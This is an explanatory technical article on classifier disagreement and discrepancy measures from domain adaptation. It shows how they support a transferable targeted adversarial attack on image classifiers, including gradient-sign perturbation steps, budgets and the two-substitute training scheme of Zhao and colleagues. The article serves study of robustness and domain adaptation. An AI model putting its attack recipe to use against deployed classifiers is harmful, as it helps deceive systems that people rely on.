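# Using classifier disagreement to estimate model discrepancy and to find robust adversarial perturbations

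## Adversarial perturbations, unseen models and disagreement

Classifier disagreement is the share of inputs to which two classifiers give different labels. Researchers measure it to estimate how much the plausible models for a task can differ, since two classifiers with the same accuracy need not make the same mistakes. Disagreement is also useful in adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The attacker often cannot inspect the target classifier and has to prepare the alteration on other models. In *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022) proposed preparing it on two models trained to disagree with each other. They argued that an alteration that misleads both models has a good chance of misleading a third.

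### Classifiers and losses

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and computes one number for each class, called a score or logit. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. To turn scores into probabilities, practitioners use the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

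Here $z_k$ is the score of class $k$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and owl become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the predicted label is cat.

The 0-1 loss is 1 when the predicted label is wrong and 0 when it is right, so its average over a set of inputs is the error rate. It is hard to train on directly because a slight change to the classifier's parameters usually changes none of the predicted labels. The loss then stays the same, so it can't be used to work out which way to adjust the parameters. Training instead minimises a surrogate loss, which is a differentiable substitute for the 0-1 loss. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives the true label $y$. With the scores above, the cross-entropy is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows an owl.

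### Perturbations and attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small, bounded change to an input, chosen to make a classifier make a mistake. The bound is most often on the maximum norm, the largest change to any single value in the image. For an image $x$, the attacker must choose a perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, describes a budget of $\epsilon = 16$ as common practice. A value of 120 may then end up anywhere from 104 to 136. The attacker may change every value at once, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them.

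Random perturbations of the same size as adversarial ones seldom cause errors. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves this for linear classifiers on a fairly broad family of data distributions. With high probability, the classifier labels the data correctly and still does so under random perturbations, but errs under small adversarial ones. Testing a classifier with random noise therefore gives little information about how it behaves under attack.

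An attacker who has the model's parameters can find a perturbation by calculating gradients as in training, but for the pixels instead of the parameters. The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) checks whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the cross-entropy on the true label. It then moves every value a small step in that direction, cuts any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit, and repeats. Wang and colleagues take ten steps of 1.6 each.

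This attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the target class, a wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. To achieve this, the attacker lowers the cross-entropy on the target class instead of raising it on the true class.

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers perturb images during training and train the model to label the perturbed versions correctly. This lowers accuracy on clean data, meaning unaltered inputs from the distribution the model was trained on. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the most robust of them labels 78.80% of clean images correctly and 62.12% under attack with a budget of 4, while the best ordinary model reaches 91.00% on clean images.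 Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture; between models with matched architectures, the average drop on ImageNet was 8.52 points. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024, and the budget is a quarter of the 16 common in work on transfer. Published robustness figures have also often been too high. Croce and Hein tested 49 defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that they measured lower accuracy than the original publications in all but one case, and more than 30 points lower in eight. Bunzel's figures come from AutoAttack, so they should be less inflated than most.

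### Substitute models and unseen models

Gradient attacks need the model's parameters, which owners of commercial systems rarely release. Some attackers instead send queries and adjust the perturbation based on the outputs. A transfer attack needs neither queries nor the parameters of the model under attack. In the setting that *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes, the attacker has full access to one or more substitute models, including their parameters and gradients, and sends nothing to the model under attack, the unseen model, until the perturbation is finished. Many papers call the substitute a "surrogate" and the unseen model the "black-box", "victim" or "target" model. A perturbation made on substitute models transfers when it succeeds against an unseen model.

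In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to adversarial perturbations in deep networks and reported that perturbations made on one network often fool others with a different architecture or different training data. Later studies, which *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) reviews, found similarities between the perturbations that work on related architectures. Transfer rates vary widely. When Wang and colleagues made I-FGSM perturbations on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the attack succeeded on 99.6% of images against ResNet-50 itself. The rate was 36.5% against VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 7.5% against ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different internal design. Newer untargeted attacks transfer far better, and the best of the gradient-based ones reached 95.3% on VGG-16 and 68.4% on ViT.

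Targeted attacks are harder to transfer, because the unseen model has to predict one particular class out of a thousand. The SU attack reached its target class on 100% of images with ResNet-50, the substitute model, but on only 6.2% with VGG-16 and 0.9% with ViT. Success on the substitute was therefore a poor guide to success on the other models. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) criticizes transfer attacks in general for having no guarantee of success, however well they do on average.

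### Disagreement, with an example

What separates the substitute from the unseen model, for the attacker's purposes, is how often they give different labels to the same perturbed inputs. For classifiers $h$ and $h'$ and a distribution of inputs $D$, the disagreement is

$$\mathrm{dis}_D(h,h') = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[h(x) \ne h'(x)\right]$$

where $h(x)$ is the predicted label. Only the labels matter; two classifiers that both output "cat", one with probability 0.99 and the other with 0.40, agree. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, write the error rate in the same notation, as disagreement with the function that gives every input its true label. The failure rate of a targeted attack fits too: it is the model's disagreement with a function that labels everything as the target class.

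Suppose two classifiers, A and B, sort ten pictures into cats, dogs and owls. An attacker then perturbs each picture, using A as the substitute model and owl as the target class.

| Input | True label | A, clean | B, clean | A, perturbed | B, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | cat | owl | owl |
| 2 | cat | cat | cat | owl | cat |
| 3 | cat | cat | cat | owl | cat |
| 4 | cat | dog | cat | owl | owl |
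| 5 | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 6 | dog | dog | dog | owl | dog |
| 7 | dog | dog | dog | owl | owl |
| 8 | dog | dog | dog | owl | cat |
| 9 | dog | dog | cat | dog | dog |
| 10 | dog | dog | dog | owl | dog |

On the clean pictures, A errs only on input 4 and B errs only on input 9. Both are 90% accurate, and they disagree on two of the ten pictures, or 20%. Two classifiers that are both correct agree, so they can disagree only where at least one of them errs. Their disagreement rate is therefore at most the sum of their error rates, which is 20% here.

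Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a version of this bound and give a case where it still allows substantial disagreement. In their example of 100 points, four linear classifiers each get 75 right, the most any linear classifier can, and any two of the four disagree on 50 points. In real data on reoffending (COMPAS), they found a classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for over 17% of people.

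On the perturbed pictures, A and B disagree on inputs 2, 3, 6, 8 and 10, which is 50%. The same bound applies, but it is no longer restrictive because neither classifier is required to be accurate on these pictures. A now errs on eight of them and B on four. The targeted attack succeeds on eight pictures against A and on three against B. Input 8 shows a dog, but B outputs cat, which counts as a failure for the targeted attack but would be a success for an untargeted one.

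Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, state the connection with transfer as an inequality. On any set of attacked inputs, the error rates of two classifiers differ by no more than their disagreement on those inputs. Here the error rates are 80% and 40%, a difference of 40 points, which is less than the 50% disagreement. B can escape an attack made on A only by giving a different label from A, but that label can also be wrong, as it is for input 8.

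Hsu and colleagues tested the connection on small decision trees. They attacked the best tree for a dataset and ran the same perturbed inputs through other trees of nearly equal accuracy. Trees that disagreed more with the attacked tree on clean data tended to stay more accurate on the perturbed inputs. Disagreement on clean data is only a proxy for the quantity in the inequality, but a defender can compute it before any attack.

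### Searching over models and over perturbations

A transfer attacker has model A and wants to succeed against an unseen model B, but cannot measure how much the two disagree. The attacker can assume that B is accurate on clean data, because otherwise its owner would not use it. B therefore belongs to a hypothesis class (the set of classifiers under consideration) made up of classifiers that do well on clean data. Work on interpretable models studies much the same set under the name "Rashomon set", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts. That work usually treats disagreement between models as a fault to repair. For example, *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) modifies the predictions of good models to make them more consistent.

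On the same perturbed inputs, no unseen model in the class can disagree with the substitute model more than the two members of the class that disagree most with each other. This largest disagreement is the maximum model discrepancy, and the attacker can estimate it without access to the unseen model.

The attack by Zhao and colleagues alternates between two opposing searches. The first looks for a pair of classifiers that disagree as much as possible on perturbed images while both stay accurate on clean ones. The second looks for perturbations that make even this pair agree on the target class.

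In the table, an attacker who tests only on A counts eight successes. With B as a second substitute, the count falls to three (inputs 1, 4 and 7), and the attacker revises the perturbations for the other seven. Agreement alone does not make an attack successful, since A and B also agree on inputs 5 and 9, where both give the true label. The attacker then trains A and B further so that they disagree on the new perturbations as well. The perturbations that survive should depend less on the peculiarities of any one classifier.

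The argument has a gap because two trained classifiers are a small sample of the class, so the disagreement between them is only a lower bound on the maximum. A perturbation that succeeds against both may still fail against an accurate model that differs from them.

The word "robust" has two meanings in this literature. A robust perturbation succeeds against many different models, including ones that weren't used to make it, while a robust model resists perturbations. Zhao and colleagues use the word both for adversarial examples that still work on a different model and for the defended models on which they test those examples. Perturbations that are robust by most standards can fail almost completely against a robust model. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, perturbations from Zhao's method reached the target class on 89.2% of images with VGG-16 but on only 0.2% with an adversarially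 trained model.

Training classifiers to disagree is useful for more than attacks. The pair's disagreement estimates the discrepancy of the class. Defenders can also use disagreement to detect adversarial inputs. In *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017) use a group of classifiers that rejects an input when its members agree too little. Defenders can also try to remove the disagreement. *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust* (2021), which studies software that looks for security flaws in code, trains two classifiers to disagree on altered programs and then trains the features they share until the two agree again. Rosenfeld and Garg use disagreement in a setting without an attacker, to estimate how badly a classifier might do on new, unlabelled data. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the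 first on familiar data and disagree with it on the new data. The more the critic disagrees on the new data, the higher the first classifier's error could be.

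## How disagreement measures the discrepancy of a hypothesis class

The maximum model discrepancy comes from domain adaptation, a branch of machine learning in which developers train a classifier on one distribution of inputs and use it on another. A company might train a spam filter on its current users' email and then use it for a new user, whose messages are different and unlabeled. The training distribution is called the source, $S$, and the new one is called the shifted distribution, $T$. In an attack, $S$ is the clean data and $T$ is the distribution of perturbed inputs.

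### Disagreement on two distributions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, measured the difference between $S$ and $T$ by how much the disagreement between two classifiers can change from one to the other. For a hypothesis class $H$, the HΔH-divergence is

$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = \sup_{h,h' \in H} \left| \mathrm{dis}_T(h,h') - \mathrm{dis}_S(h,h') \right|$$

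where sup, the supremum, is the largest value over all pairs, or the limit they approach if no pair reaches it. Ben-David and colleagues double this quantity, but many later papers don't. The Δ stands for the symmetric difference. For classifiers with two classes, 0 and 1, this is the set of inputs that exactly one of the two puts in class 1, which is the set on which they disagree.

Any pair of classifiers gives a test for which of the two distributions an input came from. The test predicts "shifted" when the classifiers disagree and "source" when they agree. On an equal mix of inputs from the two distributions, its accuracy is $(1 + \mathrm{dis}_T - \mathrm{dis}_S)/2$. For example, if the pair disagrees on 60% of shifted inputs and 10% of source inputs, the test is 75% accurate.

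The variation distance is a more general measure, which compares the probabilities of every possible set of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues objected that finite samples of arbitrary distributions are not enough to estimate it accurately, and that it includes differences that don't affect any classifier in the class. The HΔH-divergence considers only sets on which two classifiers in the class disagree, and unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it if the class has limited complexity.

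### Ben-David's error bound

Ben-David and colleagues used the divergence to bound a classifier's error rate on the shifted distribution. For every $h$ in the class,

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{g \in H}\left[\mathrm{err}_S(g) + \mathrm{err}_T(g)\right]$$

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. For any three labelling functions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the disagreement between $f_1$ and $f_3$ is at most the disagreement between $f_1$ and $f_2$ plus that between $f_2$ and $f_3$. This holds because if $f_1$ and $f_3$ give an input different labels, $f_2$ must disagree with at least one of them on that input.

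Let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains the minimum in $\lambda$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{err}_T(h) &\le \mathrm{dis}_T(h,h^*) + \mathrm{err}_T(h^*) \\
&\le \mathrm{dis}_S(h,h^*) + d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \mathrm{err}_T(h^*) \\
&\le \mathrm{err}_S(h) + \mathrm{err}_S(h^*) + d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \mathrm{err}_T(h^*)
\end{aligned}$$

The first and third lines apply the triangle inequality, with the true labels as one of the three functions. The second line holds because the disagreement between $h$ and $h^*$ can't grow by more than the divergence. The two errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$.

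The term $\lambda$ is the joint error, the smallest total error that a single member of the class can achieve on both distributions. If it is large, no classifier in the class does well on both, so low error on the source does not imply low error on the shifted data. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang, 2021) describes a small $\lambda$ as a realizability assumption, meaning that the class contains a classifier good enough for both distributions. In an attack, this would be a classifier that labels both clean and perturbed inputs correctly.

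Computing $\lambda$ requires labels for the shifted data, which are missing in domain adaptation. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the bounds in this field and marks most of them, including Ben-David's, as containing a term that can't be estimated. Researchers usually assume that this term is small. Sicilia and colleagues point out that changing the features also changes $\lambda$, so the assumption can fail when a network learns new features. Suppose a network gives shifted cats the features of source dogs, and shifted dogs the features of source cats. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the two distributions of features match and the divergence is zero. But any classifier that labels all the source animals correctly gets every shifted animal wrong, and $\lambda$ is 1.

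Estimating the divergence from samples adds another term. With $m$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ after the addition of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For thresholds on a line that all put class 1 on the right, $d$ is 1. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution and $\delta = 0.05$, the term is about 0.19. For a class with a VC dimension of one million and a million inputs from each distribution it is above 21, although no error rate can exceed 1. Rosenfeld and Garg call such bounds "usually vacuous in real world settings".

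### Fixing one of the classifiers

The proof uses the divergence only once, for the pair $h$ and $h^*$, and someone who wants to bound the error of a particular classifier already knows $h$. There is then no need to search over every pair. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, therefore fix $h$ and search only for the other classifier:

$$d_{h,H}(S,T) = \sup_{h' \in H} \left( \mathrm{dis}_T(h,h') - \mathrm{dis}_S(h,h') \right)$$

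They call this the disparity discrepancy. Its definition omits the absolute value because only an increase in disagreement from $S$ to $T$ can raise the bound. It is never larger than the HΔH-divergence and can replace it in Ben-David's bound. It is also easier to optimise. The HΔH-divergence requires a search over pairs, which may end at two classifiers that are both very different from any a developer would use.

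Rosenfeld and Garg start from the same difference but define it for a given pair, without a maximum:

$$\Delta(h,h') = \mathrm{dis}_T(h,h') - \mathrm{dis}_S(h,h')$$

This is the disagreement discrepancy, which is negative if the two classifiers disagree more on the source than on the shifted data. In practice, $h$ is the classifier under study, and researchers train the critic, $h'$, to maximize $\Delta$. The largest value of $\Delta$ over all critics in the class is the disparity discrepancy.

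Rosenfeld and Garg use a drawing of points in a plane, classified by straight lines, to illustrate the advantage of fixing $h$. Two lines can disagree on all the shifted points and none of the source points, so the HΔH-divergence is 1 and the bound is useless. But if $h$ is the line that separates the source classes with the widest margin, the largest disagreement discrepancy is only about 0.5.

They assume that both distributions share one true labelling function. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) drops this assumption, and the joint error then reappears in the bound.

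### Disagreement on one set of inputs

The maximum model discrepancy that Zhao and colleagues use in their attack involves no subtraction. For a set of perturbed inputs $Q$, it is

$$M_H(Q) = \sup_{h,h' \in H} \mathrm{dis}_Q(h,h')$$

Neither classifier is fixed, because the attacker doesn't know the unseen model and can choose the substitute. The clean data don't appear explicitly in the formula, but they determine the hypothesis class, whose members must do well on them.

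| Measure | Search over | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| HΔH-divergence | two classifiers | change between two distributions |
| Disparity discrepancy | one classifier, the other fixed | change between two distributions |
| Disagreement discrepancy | none for a given pair; one classifier when training a critic | change between two distributions |
| Maximum model discrepancy | two classifiers | one set of inputs |

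*Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Saito, Watanabe et al., 2017) explains how the HΔH-divergence relates to a maximum on one distribution. Two classifiers that are both accurate on the source data must mostly agree there, so the source term is close to zero and only the disagreement on the shifted data $T$ remains. More precisely, if no member of the class errs on more than a share $r$ of source inputs, any two members disagree on at most $2r$ of them, and the divergence and the maximum model discrepancy on $T$ differ by at most $2r$. If every member is at least 95% accurate on the clean source data, the difference is at most ten percentage points, and with perfect accuracy the two are equal.

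### An example with thresholds

Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Clean inputs of class 0 are spread evenly over $[0, 0.4]$ and those of class 1 over $[0.6, 1]$, in equal numbers. A threshold classifier outputs class 1 for inputs above its threshold and class 0 for the rest. Every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 has an error rate of zero on clean data, so the hypothesis class consists of these thresholds.

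The thresholds all agree on clean data. Two thresholds disagree only on inputs that lie between them, so 0.4 and 0.6 disagree most. The maximum model discrepancy is therefore the share of perturbed points between 0.4 and 0.6.

An attacker can move a class 0 point that starts at 0.38 by at most 0.25. The unseen model is a threshold drawn uniformly from the gap.

| New position | Size of change | Thresholds that err | Do 0.4 and 0.6 disagree? |
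|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0 | none | no |
| 0.51 | 0.13 | 55% | yes |
| 0.63 | 0.25 | all | no |

At 0.51 the point is above every threshold between 0.4 and 0.51, a range that covers 0.11 of the 0.2-wide gap, or 55%. An attacker who tested this perturbation only against a threshold of 0.45 would count it as a success. At 0.63 the point is beyond the whole gap, and the attack works on every classifier in the class. The disagreement is zero there, but it is also zero if the attacker leaves the point at 0.38, where no classifier errs.

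The same thing happens with many points. Suppose the attacker moves every class 0 point to the right by the full 0.25, which spreads them evenly from 0.25 to 0.65. Half of the points are now in the gap, so the maximum model discrepancy is 50%. One in eight is above 0.6, where every threshold misclassifies it. The error rate across all the moved points ranges from 62.5% for a threshold of 0.4 to 12.5% for a threshold of 0.6. If the attacker returns the points in the gap to where they started, the discrepancy falls to zero, but the attack then succeeds on only 12.5% of points against every threshold. It is now weaker against every threshold except 0.6, where its success rate is unchanged.

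In this example, the error bounds are tight for some classifiers and loose for others. Before the attacker moves any points back, the source error is 0, the divergence is 0.5 and the joint error is 0.125, which the threshold at 0.6 attains. Ben-David's bound is therefore 62.5% for every member of the class. That is the exact error rate of the threshold at 0.4, but five times that of the threshold at 0.6. Fixing the classifier, and measuring only how much other members disagree with it, lowers the bound for the threshold at 0.5. No other member disagrees with that threshold on more than 25% of the points, so its bound falls to 37.5%, which is its actual error rate. The bound for the threshold at 0.6 stays at 62.5%, because the threshold at 0.4 disagrees with it on half the points and nobody can tell from unlabelled data alone which of the two is wrong.

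### Why the classifiers must be accurate on clean data

If the classifiers didn't have to be accurate on clean data, the class would contain every threshold from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0 puts every point above 0 in class 1, and a threshold of 1 puts every point in class 0. Both are right on only half of the clean data, but they disagree on practically every input. The maximum model discrepancy would then be 100% for any perturbation that keeps the points between 0 and 1. The point at 0.63 would score no better than the point at 0.51, so the discrepancy couldn't help in choosing between perturbations.

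Measures that subtract the disagreement on source data avoid this problem, since the classifiers 0 and 1 disagree on all the source data too and the difference is zero. Inaccurate classifiers can inflate these measures in other ways. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with threshold classifiers that may put class 1 on either side. The source data lie in a narrow interval around 0.5, the shifted data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the correct threshold is 0.5 for both. If the narrow interval runs from 0.45 to 0.55, the HΔH-divergence is 0.9, and the disparity discrepancy is still 0.45 for the correct classifier. Yet adaptation is easy here, because any threshold that does well on the narrow interval must be close to 0.5 and will do well everywhere. When the paper admits only classifiers with a source error below 25%, the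 largest increase in disagreement from source to shifted data is zero.

The restricted measure is no longer zero when the distributions are exchanged. A threshold at 0.51 errs on 1% of the wide distribution but 10% of the narrow one. If the class contains every threshold with at most 1% error on the wide distribution, the restricted measure is 0.18. The HΔH-divergence is 0.9 in both directions, so it doesn't show that one direction is easier than the other.

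Zhang and colleagues prove that the error bound still holds under the restriction as long as the permitted source error $r$ is larger than the joint error $\lambda$. The source error of $h^*$ is at most $\lambda$, so $h^*$ remains in the class and the proof works as before. Setting $r$ too low may exclude $h^*$, but setting it higher than necessary may make the discrepancy larger than it needs to be.

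An attacker faces a similar choice. If the unseen threshold may err on up to 5% of clean data, the class extends from 0.36 to 0.64. The point at 0.38 can still move only as far as 0.63, so thresholds between 0.63 and 0.64 now label it correctly, and the attack succeeds against about 96% of the class instead of all of it. Zhao and colleagues discourage errors without setting a maximum, by adding the classification loss on clean images to the training objective of both substitutes. Saito and colleagues used a similar loss when they trained classifiers to disagree, and found that their adaptation method performed significantly worse without it.

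Accuracy on clean data is not enough if the class is too flexible. Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability in Deep Learning*, warn that both the HΔH-divergence and the disparity discrepancy become meaningless when the hypothesis space is too large, as is common with deep networks. Writing the disagreement discrepancy as a sum over inputs shows why. Each input $x$ on which $h$ and $h'$ disagree contributes $p_T(x) - p_S(x)$, the difference between its probabilities under the two distributions. A critic that can choose any label for any input will disagree wherever this difference is positive. The total is then the variation distance (without the factor of two in Ben-David's version), regardless of how good the classifier is. It equals 1 if no perturbed image is identical to a clean image.

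Such a critic would agree with $h$ on every clean image, so requiring clean accuracy wouldn't exclude it. In the threshold example, the class is small because each member has only one boundary. For image classifiers, the limits on the class have to come from the architecture, pre-training and how far training moves the network. Jiang and colleagues recommend pre-training for this reason.

### Why a trained pair gives only a lower estimate

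The disagreement of a trained pair is a lower bound on the maximum and can be far below it. In the threshold example with every class 0 point moved by 0.25, a pair with thresholds at 0.45 and 0.52 disagrees on 17.5% of the points, while the maximum is 50%.

This error makes an attack look more successful than it is. If the attacker uses the same pair as substitutes, they can move the point at 0.38 to 0.53 and stop there, since both substitutes then output class 1 and their disagreement is zero. Yet 35% of the thresholds in the class, those above 0.53, still label the point correctly. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) points out the same weakness in error bounds, where underestimating the discrepancy makes the bound look tighter than it should and can make it invalid.

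Finding the best pair of thresholds is quick, but the search is intractable for neural networks. Rosenfeld and Garg say this is true even when one classifier is fixed. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, as they do for the error rate. To get closer to the maximum, Rosenfeld and Garg train critics from several starting points with different settings and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

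Better optimisation may not be enough to find the largest disagreement discrepancy. Marchant and colleagues prove that with more than two classes, a critic can minimise earlier surrogate losses perfectly and still miss it. The problem occurs with inputs that are somewhat more common in the shifted data than in the source data. Disagreeing with the classifier on these inputs would raise the discrepancy, but minimising the surrogate loss makes the critic agree. Mishra and Liu had already noticed that training was unstable where the two distributions overlap, because the critic has to agree and disagree with the classifier on the same inputs.

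Marchant and colleagues proposed a new loss and compared it with Rosenfeld and Garg's on 130 combinations of models and distribution shifts. They couldn't compute the true maximum disagreement, so they used the larger of the two losses' values as the reference. The new loss reached this reference in almost 80% of cases. In the rest, the older loss found more disagreement, so even the better method often falls short of what is achievable. The true maximum could be higher than the reference in all 130 cases.

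The choice of networks also limits the search. Zhao and colleagues further train two pretrained substitute models. The unseen model may have a different architecture and disagree with both in ways that neither can learn.

A trained pair's disagreement can also be too high. If training has made the two classifiers less accurate on clean data than the class allows, they no longer belong to the class, and their disagreement is not a lower bound on its maximum model discrepancy. Disagreement on the training inputs is not a lower bound either, because the classifiers may have fitted those inputs individually. Zhao and colleagues train their pair to maximise the distance between the two models' outputs, which can be large even when both predict the same label. To estimate a lower bound, one has to check the pair's accuracy on clean data and then count differing labels on perturbed inputs that were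 not used to train it.

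## Training classifiers to disagree while keeping them accurate on clean data

The attack by Zhao and colleagues adapts maximum classifier discrepancy, a training method that Saito and colleagues designed for domain adaptation. Earlier methods trained a network to tell source features from shifted ones, then changed the features until the network could no longer tell them apart. Saito and colleagues objected that the two sets of features can match overall while many shifted images still lie near a boundary between classes, where predicted labels are unreliable. They used disagreement between two classifiers to find these images.

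### Maximum classifier discrepancy in three steps

The network has a feature extractor, $G$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and two small networks called heads, $F_1$ and $F_2$. Each head turns the features into class probabilities. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train the extractor and both heads to classify the labelled source images.
2. Freeze the extractor. Train the heads to give different outputs on the shifted images while they still classify the source images correctly.
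3. Freeze the heads. Change the extractor so that the heads give similar outputs on the shifted images.

In symbols, the steps are

$$\min_{G,F_1,F_2} \mathcal{L}_S, \qquad \min_{F_1,F_2} \left(\mathcal{L}_S - D_T\right), \qquad \min_{G} D_T$$

where $\mathcal{L}_S$ is the cross-entropy of the heads on the source images and $D_T$ is the average distance between their outputs on the shifted images. For $K$ classes,

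$$D_T = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left|p_{1k}(x) - p_{2k}(x)\right|\right]$$

Here $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the probabilities that the two heads give to class $k$. The sum of absolute differences is the L1 distance.

The second step trains the two heads to disagree wherever the source labels don't constrain their predictions. If the heads now disagree on an image, its features are probably unlike those of any source image. The third step changes the image's features so that even these two heads agree on it.

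The third step alone could succeed by giving every shifted image the same features, which would make the classifier useless. The first step counteracts this by training the same extractor to keep the source classes apart. *Gotta Adapt 'Em All* (2018) describes the method in two steps instead of three and includes the source classification loss in the step that trains the extractor to reduce the discrepancy.

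Saito and colleagues illustrated the steps with points in a plane forming two interlocking crescents, one for each class. They rotated the crescents by 30 degrees to create the shifted data. Two classifiers trained only on the source points learned almost the same boundary, so comparing them gave little information about the rotated points. After training with the first two steps, the classifiers disagreed on a large share of the rotated points. With all three steps, they agreed again and classified most of the rotated points correctly.

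Their best-known experiment used photographs of house numbers as the source images and handwritten digits as the shifted images. Training a network only on the house numbers gave 67.1% accuracy on the handwritten digits. Maximum classifier discrepancy raised this to 96.2%, with the third step repeated four times for each batch of images. Zhao and colleagues' attack reduces the classifiers' disagreement by changing the perturbations instead of the features.

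### A pair or a single critic

Saito's method trains both heads, whereas a critic learns to disagree with a fixed classifier. In *Multiple Classifiers Based Adversarial Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Yang, Kim and Wang (2021) extended Saito's method to any number of classifiers, with a loss that pushes them all to differ from one another. They argued that the boundary learned by two classifiers may represent the shifted data poorly. The number of classes limits how many classifiers can all disagree on an input. For example, if there are only two possible labels, at least two of any three classifiers must agree.

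Marchant and colleagues describe several critic methods as versions of one objective, which trains the critic to match some set of labels on the source data and to disagree with a fixed classifier on the shifted data. A weight $\alpha$ sets the importance of disagreement. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023) used such a critic to detect harmful changes in a classifier's inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues (2023) trained members of an ensemble in a similar way.

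| Method | Learns | Labels to match on source data | Differs on shifted data from | Weight on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saito and colleagues | two heads | true labels | the other head | 1 |
| Rosenfeld and Garg | one critic | those of the fixed classifier | the fixed classifier | 1 |
| Ginsberg and colleagues | one critic | true labels | the fixed classifier | about 1/N, for N source inputs |
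| Pagliardini and colleagues | one ensemble member | true labels | another member | tuned |

A critic can learn to match either the fixed classifier's predictions on source data, as Rosenfeld and Garg's does, or the true labels. These targets differ only where the fixed classifier is wrong, so the first kind of critic has to copy its errors and the second has to correct them.

### Shared features and starting points

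Saito's classifier heads share a feature extractor. If the extractor gives two images the same features, each head gives them the same output, so the heads can disagree only about distinctions that the features preserve. Two separate networks can also learn different features. This is useful to an attacker because the unseen target model has its own features, but using two networks takes about twice the memory and makes the hypothesis class more flexible.

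At the other extreme, Rosenfeld and Garg use a single linear layer as the critic. Its input is either the fixed classifier's features or only its scores. With ten classes, a critic that uses only the scores has 110 trainable parameters.

Two heads that start out identical may never separate. Their L1 distance is zero, and gradient software usually sets the gradient of an absolute value at zero to zero. If both heads train on the same source images, the classification loss also updates them identically. Saito and colleagues therefore gave the heads different random starting values. A critic can start as an exact copy of the fixed classifier, because its loss compares its scores with a label and has a nonzero gradient even when the critic and classifier agree.

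### The weight between accuracy and disagreement

If the clean loss dominates, the two classifiers learn nearly the same boundary, as in the crescent example without the second step. If the disagreement term dominates, they lose accuracy on clean data, and in the extreme case one head outputs "cat" for every input and the other outputs "dog".

The weight determines which of these outcomes occurs. For example, suppose there are three groups of inputs, and a critic can choose separately for each whether to agree with the fixed classifier.

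| Group | Share of source data | Share of shifted data | Ratio of source to shifted | Effect of disagreeing on the discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | +10 points |
| B | 9% | 30% | 0.3 | +21 points |
| C | 51% | 20% | 2.55 | −31 points |

The critic should disagree wherever the ratio is below the weight $\alpha$. With a weight of 1, it should disagree on groups A and B, for a disagreement discrepancy of 31 points. With a weight of 0.5, it should disagree only on group B, and with a weight of 0.1, nowhere. With a weight of 3, it should disagree everywhere, including on all the source data.

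Ginsberg's weight of $1/N$ is very cautious. With 10,000 source images, one extra error on them raises the critic's loss by as much as disagreeing on every shifted input could lower it. The critic can therefore disagree on shifted inputs only in ways that don't add errors on the source data.

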